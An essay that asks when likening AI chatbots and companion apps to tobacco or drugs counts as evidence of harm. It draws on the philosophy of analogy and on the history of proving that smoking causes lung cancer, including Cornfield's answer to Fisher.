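# Comparing AI Products with Tobacco and Drugs: When the Analogy Is Evidence of Harm, and How to Use Base Rates

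## What people claim when they compare AI products with tobacco or drugs

Critics, politicians and a few people in the AI industry have compared chatbots to cigarettes, opioids and other products that sold well for decades while injuring their buyers. This is an argument from analogy, which uses a case whose outcome is well known to draw a conclusion about one whose outcome is not yet known. The known case is usually tobacco, because its history is so complete. Doctors showed that smoking kills, the companies publicly denied it although they knew better, and governments reduced smoking with labels, bans and age limits. The new case is the AI product, which here means a consumer service that runs on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write its own. The main examples are general chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, which play the part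 of a friend or partner.

People who compare AI products with tobacco or drugs often mean quite different things. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, opens her essay *We've been here before!* (2026) with a 1969 cigarette advertisement in which a man blows smoke into a woman's face. She argues that companies in many industries have lied to sell products, and that nothing suggests the AI industry is an exception. She writes little there about what chatbots do to their users, and uses tobacco to illustrate the tactics companies use. In the 1990s Philip Morris ran a ten-year "sound science" campaign to stir up controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. More recently the four largest tobacco companies have put billions into firms that make medicines, including some for illnesses that smoking causes, and the industry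 still publishes medical research. Guest argues that AI companies also fund researchers and institutes, and that the conflicts of interest often go unmentioned. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a longer position paper by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, argues that universities are accepting the AI industry's rhetoric as they once accepted that of the tobacco and petroleum industries.

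The funding is on public record, and it gives companies a motive and an opportunity to distort research. Only documents or witnesses can show whether the companies also know of a particular harm and hide it. In the tobacco case, litigation made such documents public.

Journalists tend to speak of a "Big Tobacco moment", a reference to the 1990s, when almost every US state sued the cigarette companies. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, applied the phrase to chatbots a week after Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Politico, in *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, reported that AI companies fear such a moment, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight more state suits in October. Stan took the phrase from Senator Ed Markey, who was talking about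 social media when he said in March that the moment had arrived for Big Tech.

The year's most quoted version of the comparison is misapplied in the same way. Mette Frederiksen, then acting prime minister of Denmark, said that if she had small children today, she would rather have them smoke than leave them alone on social media. Republic World's *Danish PM Frederiksen Ignites Online Debate* reports that she said it at a conference on artificial intelligence and child safety, which is probably why people cite it in arguments about AI. But she was talking about platforms like Instagram, so it is a mistake to cite her remark as a warning about chatbots.

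Executives at AI companies have also made the comparison. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies that know of dangers and keep quiet could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies. The dangers he names in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* are lost jobs, misuse and loss of control over the model, not addiction to chatbots. An earlier warning from OpenAI's then chief technology officer that AI could be "extremely addictive" is closer to a comparison with drugs. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab cited it in an essay on AI companionship.

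The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch makes the opposite comparison to Amodei's. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, it likens the chiefs of "Big AI" to those of Big Tobacco because they talked up the risk that AI might wipe out humanity. The comparison is half-joking, since AlgorithmWatch imagines a secret meeting and then says that opportunism is the likelier explanation. If both silence and loud warnings about danger make a company resemble a tobacco company, we learn very little about the company from the resemblance. A comparison of conduct has to specify which evidence a company held and what it told the public at the time.

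### Three claims in one slogan

"AI is the new tobacco" combines three claims that need different evidence. The harm comparison is the claim that AI products injure or addict their users as tobacco or drugs do, which studies of users could test. The conduct comparison is the claim that AI companies hide or dispute evidence as tobacco companies did. Testing it requires internal documents, funding records and testimony rather than studies of users. The policy comparison is the claim that the response to tobacco shows how and when to regulate AI products. Judging it requires knowing what made age limits, advertising bans and warning labels effective against smoking, and whether the same conditions hold for software.

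Some people make only one of these claims. In a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes a playbook for manufacturing doubt that passed from tobacco companies to fossil fuel companies, which is a claim about conduct. Others make all of them. One is Bernd Stahl, who studies technology and responsibility at the University of Nottingham. His essay, republished by the website Stuff, describes compulsive use and emotional dependency (harm), recalls that tobacco companies knew their product was addictive and denied it (conduct), and proposes the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty as a precedent for bringing governments, researchers and civil society together (policy). He adds, "AI is not tobacco, of course", and says that generative AI is not formally recognized as addictive.

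The strength of Stahl's harm claim varies with the audience. In the essay, he writes that his paper with Ali and colleagues, *Big tech, the state, or you?*, points to "strong evidence" of addictive properties, but the paper's abstract describes "preliminary evidence". *Big tech, the state, or you?* is mainly about who should carry responsibility, and it warns that companies that refuse responsibility may face consequences like those faced by the tobacco and pharmaceutical industries. That could happen even if the evidence of addiction stayed preliminary, since companies can be sued and lose their reputation over what they concealed.

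In *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (3 June 2026), the British anti-smoking charity ASH (Action on Smoking and Health) responds to Frederiksen, the British politician Wes Streeting and a report from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. ASH finds that all of them meant something narrower than the headlines suggested. Streeting was comparing the companies' tactics. The Academy had compared doctors' current worry about children online to the worry of an earlier generation of doctors as the effects of smoking emerged. Frederiksen later explained that she wanted to draw attention to online risks, not play down smoking.

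ASH accepts that technology firms, like tobacco firms, lobby hard against rules that would cost them money. It also accepts the parallel in policy. Smoking fell because governments kept acting, with smoke-free workplaces, standardised packs, graphic warnings and now an age of sale that rises every year, not because the industry changed voluntarily. But ASH declines to rank the harms. It says that cigarettes kill nearly two-thirds of long-term users, and that asking whether social media is "as harmful as" cigarettes oversimplifies two different problems. ASH writes that "harm is not a competition" and that concerns about social media deserve serious attention in their own right.

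The charity has reason to keep smoking at the top of the list of preventable killers and to present its own field as the model for others. Its central lesson is that industries that profit from harmful products cannot be relied on to fix them. This applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is harmful, which the history of tobacco control cannot establish. The policy comparison therefore depends on some claim of harm, though the harm need not be of tobacco's size or kind.

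The comparisons of harm, company conduct and policy can each hold without the other two, as three versions of an invented companion app show. In the first, heavy use leaves people isolated and unable to stop, the company publishes this as soon as it finds out, and a nightly cut-off in the software cures the problem within weeks. The harm comparison is true, but the company behaved nothing like Philip Morris, and regulators have nothing to learn from tobacco law. In the second, a small internal study points to harm, managers hide it and pay friendly academics to create doubt, and large trials later show that the result was a fluke. The managers acted like tobacco executives, but the product is harmless and needs no tobacco-style regulation. In the third, the app doesn't addict people or make them ill, but it shows sexual material to children, and the company says so openly. Only the policy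 comparison holds, because the remedy that works is an age limit with fines for sellers, copied from tobacco law.

The claims can still be evidence for one another. People rarely hide good news, so a hidden study is some reason to suspect harm, though the study itself would be much stronger evidence.

People can make the policy claim without mentioning tobacco. In her keynote address at the European Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Children in May 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used cars instead. She argued that manufacturers must make vehicles safe and that nobody expects children to design their own seatbelts. She too was speaking mainly of social media. The choice of precedent matters because society wants people to keep using cars despite the danger, which leads to safety standards, while health authorities want people to give up cigarettes altogether.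 Other people distrust rules borrowed from any earlier product. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns of moral panic and complains that many chatbot bills merely copy measures that failed on social media.

### Which products, and which harms

Officials have been more specific than essayists about the products they mean. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general, nearly every one in the country according to the Connecticut Attorney General's office, wrote to demand safety reforms. The thirteen addressees listed by Inside Investigator include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI and Replika. The letter therefore covers both general-purpose assistants and apps designed to simulate a relationship. Evidence about one kind may not apply to the other, although the two overlap, since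 many people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. Guest's criticism is broader still and covers the use of AI in universities generally.

The alleged harms vary just as much. People use the word "addiction" for dependence, and Stahl's examples are compulsive use of chatbot companions and the loss of real friends. Loneliness comes up constantly, but writers disagree about whether it is a cause or an effect. An opinion column in The Irish Times (2026) treats reliance on an AI companion as an expression of loneliness, while others see it as a cause. Delusion comes up less often. OSNews quotes a Guardian report on an Amsterdam IT consultant with no history of mental illness who, within months of downloading ChatGPT, had put €100,000 into a business built on a delusion, been hospitalised three times and tried to kill himself. Self-harm is central to the lawsuits, and Florida's complaint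 alleges that ChatGPT drove users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings.

Teachers complain about loss of skill. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest says that students who learn through automation may never acquire critical thinking or writing skills. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) makes a similar claim about overreliance in general. Replication Index's *Against the "Against"* (2025), a reply to Guest and her co-authors, objects that they treat all use as uncritical, when careful use may sharpen a person's thinking.

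Dependence is the only one of these harms with an obvious counterpart in smoking. Delusion, if chatbots cause it, looks more like a sudden, severe reaction that a few people have to a medicine. Loss of skill doesn't resemble either one. The claim that an AI product is "as harmful as tobacco" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the harm, the product and the users affected.

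### Some basic terms

The *source* of an analogy is the known case we reason from, and the *target* is the less known case we reason to. In the ASH post, tobacco is the source and social media is the target. A reader who applies the post to ChatGPT changes the target, and needs a further argument that chatbots resemble social media in the respect that matters.

A *base rate* is the share of a class of past cases that had a given outcome. If 10 of 40 food additives that came under suspicion proved harmful, the base rate of harm among suspected additives is 25 per cent. That is a reasonable first guess at the chance that the next suspected additive is harmful, before anyone has tested it.

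The *background rate* of a harm is how often it occurs among people whether or not they use the product. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users discuss suicidal intentions in a given month and that 0.07 per cent show signs of psychosis or mania. That is 1,500 and 700 people in every million users, but some of them would have been in the same state without ChatGPT, and we cannot work out how many from the estimates alone.

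*Relative risk* is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users. If 3 in 1,000 users of a companion app become depressed within a year, compared with 2 in 1,000 non-users, the relative risk is 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if the figures were 300 and 200 in 1,000, so a relative risk means little to a parent or regulator without the background rate.

*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both who uses a product and who comes to harm. Isolated people may be more likely both to download a companion app and to become depressed. If so, users will look worse off than non-users even if the app does nothing. The Amsterdam consultant told the Guardian that working from home had left him a little isolated, and we can't separate the effects of isolation from those of the chatbot using his story alone.

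A *randomised trial* deals with confounding by assigning the product at random. Researchers might toss a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers and give the app for a month to those who get heads. The two groups would then contain roughly equal numbers of isolated people, so isolation is unlikely to explain a large difference in mood at the end. Such a trial could still miss a harm that takes years to develop. It would also probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, because only about 500 people would have the app.

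## What makes an argument from analogy count as evidence

When nobody has run the trial that would settle whether a product does harm, people reason from a product they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of the argument, with S for the source and T for the target:

1. S and T share certain known features, P.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
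3. So T plausibly has Q too, or something like it.

The word "plausibly" covers a wide range of confidence. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a model made of pipes, because similar equations govern both. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used the same form of argument in 1785, when he noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. The form of the argument therefore can't explain why engineers can rely on their prediction when Reid's conclusion was only speculation.

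The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *Induction and Analogy*, calls the features that two things share their positive analogy, and the features that only one of them has their negative analogy. Philosophers now add the neutral analogy, the features of the source that are not yet known to be present or absent in the target. Q, the feature that the argument attributes to the target, always starts out in the neutral analogy. Keynes also distinguished the likenesses we know of from those that complete knowledge would reveal. An argument can look strong simply because nobody has examined the target closely enough to find the differences.

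A conclusion that claims more needs more support. Hume discussed our expectation that eggs that look alike will taste alike. Keynes pointed out that if Hume had also expected them to be equally nourishing, his conclusion would have been less probable. Similarly, the claim that an app is as habit-forming as cigarettes needs less support than the claim that it is as habit-forming and as deadly. Keynes also thought that extra cases help mainly by differing from one another. Someone who argues from cigarettes, cigars and pipes has barely more support than someone who argues from cigarettes alone.

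### Why counting similarities fails

Counting shared properties can't reliably measure the strength of an analogy, because there is no agreed way to count them. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843 that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is 0.9, provided we know both of them well. But Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, asks how anyone could compare a shared colour with a difference in size. A critic of chatbots can also count "sold by large companies", "popular with the young" and "designed for repeat use" as three similarities to cigarettes or as one, and get a different score for the same products.

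Mill's calculation also works only if the known properties are something like a random sample, but people who argue about products choose which properties to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the presentation of an analogy as always partisan, because advocates emphasize the similarities and critics emphasize the differences.

Even an honest and complete count of likenesses would mislead, because some likenesses provide no evidence. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Every swan or line matches itself. If one matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Swans of the same colour commonly live in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length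 probably gather in groups. A rule that counts every shared feature as some evidence would support that conclusion.

An additional similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which is some reason to think that Mars might support simple life. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, but it was warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Because cold hinders life, ancient Mars was more likely to support life than Mars is today, even though it had fewer similarities to Antarctica.

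Textbooks offer rules of thumb, but these can conflict. One is that an argument from analogy is stronger when its conclusion is modest, and another is that it is weaker when we know little about the things being compared. The British philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets suggestive because its conclusion was modest, while Mill dismissed it because we knew so little about the planets.

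### Hesse's conditions

The swan argument lacks any reason to expect the shared features to bring the further one with them. The British philosopher Mary Hesse made such a reason a requirement in the 1960s. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Relations across the table are likenesses and differences between the two things, and relations down a column are connections among the features of one thing. Her causal condition requires that the connections down the source's column be causal, and that we have no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target.

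Requiring a known causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path, noise and power to kill animals. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, and he suggested that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve features and this one, only that they occurred together in laboratory electricity. His guess was still sensible, and he was right to call for a test, writing "Let the experiment be made."

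Requiring a causal connection doesn't rule out every bad argument either. The philosopher of science John Norton makes this point in *The Material Theory of Induction*, against an older version of the condition from a 1936 logic textbook. He recalls that physicists once took heat for a substance because it flows from hot places to cold ones, as a fluid would. They also posited a medium for light waves, the ether, because sound waves travel through air and water waves through water. The causal link in the source was genuine, since air does carry sound, but the conclusion about light was false. Hesse's clause about the target would hardly have helped, because physicists at the time had no compelling reason to doubt the ether.

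Hesse also rejected any analogy in which the target turns out to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. Her example is the analogy between heat and flowing water. Water can change place and speed, but its quantity stays the same. After James Joule and others showed that heat converts into work, physicists could no longer say this of heat, and in Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable.

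We can't tell whether a difference between two things is essential until we know what someone wants to infer. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This is a good reason to guess, correctly, that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume, even though a box's extra dimension seems like an essential difference. Similarly, the fact that smokers burn tobacco matters a great deal if we are inferring from cigarettes that another product causes lung cancer, but hardly at all if we are inferring that its makers will hide bad news.

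### Bartha's two tests

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, built this dependence on the conclusion into his account. He also wrote the Stanford entry, so its criticisms of rival theories are his. His first test is whether the source has a clear link between the shared features and the inferred one. The link may be causal, but a mathematical proof, an explanation or a strong correlation is also enough, so Franklin's argument passes. The features of the source that the inferred feature depends on, according to this link, are the critical ones.

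The second test is whether the same link could hold in the target. For this kind of argument, Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, requires that the target have at least one of the critical features and that we know of no critical feature that it lacks.

For the rectangle, the link is a proof. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y is a constant c, and the area is x(c − x). The area is largest when x = c/2, so the sides are equal. The proof uses the formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter and a theorem of calculus about maximum values. All of these have counterparts for boxes, so the extra dimension doesn't undermine the analogy.

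An analogy between the same two products can pass the tests for one harm and fail them for another. Cigarettes are addictive largely because they deliver nicotine. Nicotine pouches, which users tuck under the lip, also deliver nicotine, so the argument that pouches are addictive passes. Cigarettes cause lung cancer because smokers inhale the smoke of burning tobacco. Pouches produce no smoke, so the argument that they cause lung cancer fails, however many other features they share with cigarettes.

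Judges reason in much the same way about liability. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer that she had no chance to examine. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a defective crane, because the injured workman could have examined the crane and knew about the defects. The court looked at the reason for the rule, and that reason didn't apply to the crane, even though a crane is far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is.

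Bartha's tests are easy to pass. One shared critical feature is enough, and ignorance about the others helps an argument pass, since we can't know of a difference that nobody has looked for. Bartha acknowledges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that his account may be too permissive. He claims only that the conclusions of arguments that pass are serious possibilities that deserve investigation.

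A failed argument from analogy does not prove the opposite conclusion either. Pietsch starts from the idea that a prediction by analogy holds exactly when the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant, then gives exceptions. One is that different causes can have the same effect, as when gravity accelerates one body and an electromagnetic field accelerates another. Chatbots contain no nicotine, which defeats an argument that depends on nicotine, but something else about them might still make people dependent.

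Pietsch also warns that a difference may be irrelevant in one setting and relevant in another. The position of the stars at someone's birth normally has no effect on that person's life, but it may affect a superstitious person if a frightening horoscope becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Local facts or general tests

Norton doubts that any set of general tests can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that however many conditions philosophers add, someone still has to use judgment to fill the gaps. In his view, an inference is supported by a particular fact that covers both things compared, which he calls the "fact of analogy".

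Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw through a telescope that bright points appeared in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and later merged with it. He compared them to mountain peaks on Earth, which catch the rising sun while the plains below are still dark. Norton thinks the inference depends on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on both bodies, and that the resemblance to Earth adds little support. Galileo could equally have pointed to a head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. He used the straight path of sunlight and some geometry to calculate that the highest mountains rose about four miles. The only risk he took was in assuming that nothing else on the moon could produce the same pattern of light.

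If Norton is right, a person who doubts an analogy should investigate the fact behind it instead of weighing likenesses against differences. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf did this when they assessed the comparison of an atomic nucleus with a drop of liquid. They listed likenesses, such as a volume roughly proportional to the number of particles. They also listed differences, such as that the particles in a nucleus follow quantum mechanics, while the molecules in a drop follow classical mechanics. Then they compared the model's predictions with measurements. The model put the energy levels of the nucleus too far apart, but it gave a good estimate of the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. Nobody could have learned from the two lists which of these predictions would be accurate.

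Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal rule exists, and that when an analogy succeeds, researchers nearly always end up with a fact that unites the two cases. But he objects that they often find this fact last. In the nineteenth century, some physicists guessed that hydrogen emits light at particular frequencies much as a tuning fork sounds particular notes, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, which was what they hoped to find out. The guess was wrong, but many people had reason to take it seriously, and Bartha argues that Norton's theory can't justify their doing so.

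Bartha seems right about the early stage of an inquiry, which is when people argue about new products. A new brand of cigarette hardly needs an analogy, because it falls under what we already know about tobacco smoke. With a new kind of product, nobody has yet established a common fact, and the comparison can only help us decide whether to look for one. Norton's advice applies to the next step, when it is better to study the doubtful link than to collect more parallels.

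### A case from pharmacology

In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine (also known as Demerol), made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. In Keynes's terms, he knew this much:

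| | Morphine | Meperidine in 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Produces an S-shaped tail in mice | Produces the same tail, and has a similar structure |
| Negative analogy | Comes from the opium poppy | Synthetic |
| Neutral analogy | Relieves pain | Not yet known |

The tail effect made this more than a loose resemblance. Similar structure alone doesn't show that a drug shares any of morphine's effects. But researchers had seen this odd effect only with morphine, which suggested that meperidine acted on the body in the same way and might therefore also relieve pain. Schaumann didn't need to know the mechanism to draw this inference. Nor did the drugs' different origins weaken it, since a molecule's effects don't depend on whether it came from a plant or a laboratory.

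Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that meperidine is an effective painkiller. The animal tests relied on an argument from analogy, from animals to human patients. Pietsch says that inferring a medicine's effect in humans from its effect in mice is reliable only if it causes recovery in both. Keynes's point about variety helps here, because an effect that appears in rats, rabbits and dogs is less likely to be peculiar to one species. But only the tests on people could show directly that the drug relieves pain in people. Those tests didn't settle whether it is also addictive like morphine, which needs a separate test.

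We also can't learn from one success how often such guesses fail. We would need to know how many other compounds resembled morphine but didn't relieve pain.

### Worth investigating, or more probable

Schaumann only had to decide whether the idea that meperidine relieved pain deserved a test, which is a yes-or-no question. He didn't have to work out how likely the idea was to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this use of an analogy from its use to make a conclusion more probable by some amount. People easily move from the first use to the second without learning anything new. For example, they start with "chatbots might be like cigarettes, so we should study them" and end up with "chatbots are probably like cigarettes".

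In Bayesian reasoning, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, a fact raises the probability of a claim only if we haven't already taken the fact into account. Suppose a reader knows that smokers light up many times a day and that some people open a companion app just as often. A columnist who compares the two gives her no new facts. If her estimate of the app's harm already reflects both facts, raising it because of the comparison would count them twice. If she had missed the connection between them, it can be reasonable to revise her estimate, but there is no accepted rule for how much.

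The philosopher Wesley Salmon suspected that scientists almost always use analogies to establish a prior, the probability they give to a claim before they count the evidence under discussion. Keynes had also thought that priors usually come from analogy. Darwin seems to have reasoned this way. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", and that he then tried to see whether natural selection explained a large number of facts. Some historians dispute this reading, but by Darwin's account the analogy gave him a reason to consider the hypothesis, and most of its support had to come from the facts.

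Pietsch thinks that analogies often provide highly reliable evidence. He therefore criticises the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which the influence of an analogy fades as observations accumulate. Hesse had already found Carnap's original system too weak to handle analogies, but in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964) she argued that a revised version could handle them.

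Pietsch's main example is the use of mice to predict how medicines will work in people. But drug researchers can experiment on the mice and check how well results in mice matched results in patients for earlier drugs. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting the effects of software from those of cigarettes. Salmon's view is therefore safer for comparisons of that kind, and the analogy should only set a starting point.

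### Questions to ask about any product analogy

These apply equally to people who attack a product and to people who defend it.

1. What exactly does the speaker infer about the new product? If it is a harm, which users suffer it, and how badly?
2. What produces that result in the known product, and how do we know?
3. Which of the shared features help to produce it? Ignore the others.
4. Does the new product lack anything that the result depends on, or have anything that would prevent it?
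5. Has anyone looked for such differences?
6. Could the new product produce the same result in another way?
7. Who chose the likenesses, and what would an opponent have chosen?
8. Does the speaker conclude only that the matter deserves study? If not, what evidence about the new product itself supports the rest?

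## How smoking was shown to cause disease

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought hospitals were merely getting better at diagnosing it. Others blamed car exhaust, tarred roads or cigarettes. The British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, both smokers, first suspected roads and cars, according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*.

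### The studies of 1950

Doll and Hill ran a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a disease (the cases), finds similar people without it (the controls), and compares their pasts. As Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, explain, their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one they also questioned a patient with some other disease, of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. In the United States, Ernst Wynder, who was still a medical student when he began, and the surgeon Evarts Graham did something similar. The results for men were:

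| | Non-smokers | Heavy smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Doll and Hill: 649 with lung cancer | 2 (0.3%) | 168 (26%) |
| Doll and Hill: 649 with other diseases | 27 (4.2%) | 84 (13%) |
| Wynder and Graham: 605 with lung cancer | 1.3% | 51.2% |
| Wynder and Graham: 882 with other diseases | 14.6% | 19.1% |

"Heavy" means at least 25 cigarettes a day in the British study and more than 20 in the American one.

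Almost all the men in the British study smoked, whether or not they had lung cancer, so the patients had to be compared with controls. The cancer patients included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, a ratio of about 324 to 1. The controls included 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers, or about 23 to 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 14. For a rare disease this is close to the relative risk, so smokers were about 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Thun points out that researchers in 1950 did not yet have this method of calculation.

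The interviewers usually knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 people whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If that belief had led interviewers to record more smoking, these people should have looked like heavy smokers too, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

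Doll and Hill also rejected the idea that lung cancer led people to smoke, because the habit always came first. They could not think of anything that would cause both the habit and a cancer 20 to 50 years later, and concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease. They were puzzled that patients with lung cancer were slightly less likely than the controls to say that they inhaled.

### Following the doctors

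Other researchers distrusted studies that began with sick people and worked backwards. Doll and Hill therefore started a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits first, then wait to see who falls ill. In 1951 they sent a questionnaire to every doctor on the British medical register. According to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, 34,440 men and 6,194 women replied.

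The two columns of figures below show yearly deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 male doctors. The first column shows the 1956 results, which *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959) reports. The second shows the 1964 results, which *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gives.

| Smoking | 1956 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Light | 47 | 57 |
| Moderate | 86 | 139 |
| Heavy | 166 | 227 |

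The lung cancer death rate among doctors rose with the amount they smoked and was lower among those who had given up. In an American study of 187,783 men, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn found 12.8 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among men who had smoked only cigarettes, about ten times the rate.

These ratios are large, but the yearly risk to any one smoker was small. At the 1956 rate, about one heavy smoker in 600 died of lung cancer each year. A doctor whose friends smoked and stayed healthy could easily have concluded that cigarettes were safe.

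### Fisher's objection

Researchers could not assign people at random to smoke. This troubled R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish the randomised experiment. In a 1957 letter he offered two other explanations for the link between smoking and cancer. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer, which would be a case of confounding.

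Fisher had some evidence. Among German twins, identical pairs had more similar smoking habits than fraternal pairs, which suggested that genes affect whether people smoke. He also pointed out that inhaling seemed to protect smokers from lung cancer, which would be strange if smoke caused the disease. But Doll and Hill had already found that this apparent protection disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, allowing for age and sex.

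In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher complained that the British researchers treated an association almost as if it were proof of a cause. He was right that an association alone cannot rule out a gene that predisposes people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. But he did not work out how strong the gene's effects would have to be to explain the association.

### Cornfield's reply

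In 1959, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors answered the objections to the research one at a time, including Fisher's, in *Smoking and lung cancer*.

1. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer, and that a hidden gene explains the whole difference between smokers and non-smokers.
2. Let *p* be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *q* the share of non-smokers who do. Let carriers have *r* times the cancer risk of everyone else.
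3. The average risk among smokers is then 1 + *p*(*r* − 1) times that of a person without the gene. Among non-smokers it is 1 + *q*(*r* − 1) times.
4. The relative risk that researchers observe is the first of these divided by the second. As *r* grows, the result gets closer and closer to *p*/*q*, but never exceeds it.
5. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. So *p*/*q* must be at least nine, which means that the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

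If 5 per cent of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 45 per cent of smokers would have to carry it, and 45 per cent would be enough only if nobody without the gene ever got lung cancer. If carriers had 50 times the risk of non-carriers, 61 per cent of smokers would have to carry it. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried the gene, it could not explain the figures, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need to have it.

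Fisher's genetic explanation was even harder to defend for heavy smokers. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that their risk of lung cancer was about 60 times that of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the conclusion of Cornfield and his colleagues that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

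Later statisticians have made the test stricter. Cornfield's reasoning shows that the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers and must also multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold. But a gene that only just met both conditions would fall well short of explaining the link between smoking and cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) takes an observed relative risk of 10.73 and supposes that a hidden factor is linked that strongly to both smoking and cancer. After allowing for that factor, smokers would still have nearly twice the risk of non-smokers.

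The argument shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and disease, but people still have to judge whether a cause that strong is likely. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that Cornfield and his colleagues had first considered the obvious alternatives, such as age, sex, city life and changes in diagnosis. Without that work, they might have missed an obvious factor that was nine times as common among smokers.

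Geneticists eventually found a gene of the kind Fisher had imagined, but it explains much less of the link between smoking and lung cancer than he thought it could. Variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) gives an odds ratio for cancer of only 1.7 for people with two copies, at a fixed level of smoking.

Fisher's theory also fitted the history badly. The death rate from lung cancer among white American men rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956, and human genes do not change that fast. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that trends like this did the most to defeat his hypothesis, since a study of identical twins in which only one smoked did not appear until 1996. A defender of the theory could still have said that carriers of the gene were reacting to something else that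 was new, such as exhaust fumes, but this would have required a second hidden cause in addition to the gene.

Cornfield's calculation is just as useful for weak associations, where it supports the sceptic. Suppose that users of a companion app are 1.5 times as likely as non-users to become depressed. Isolation alone would produce that ratio (1.8 divided by 1.2) if it tripled the risk of depression and affected 40 per cent of users but only 10 per cent of non-users, a difference that would not be surprising.

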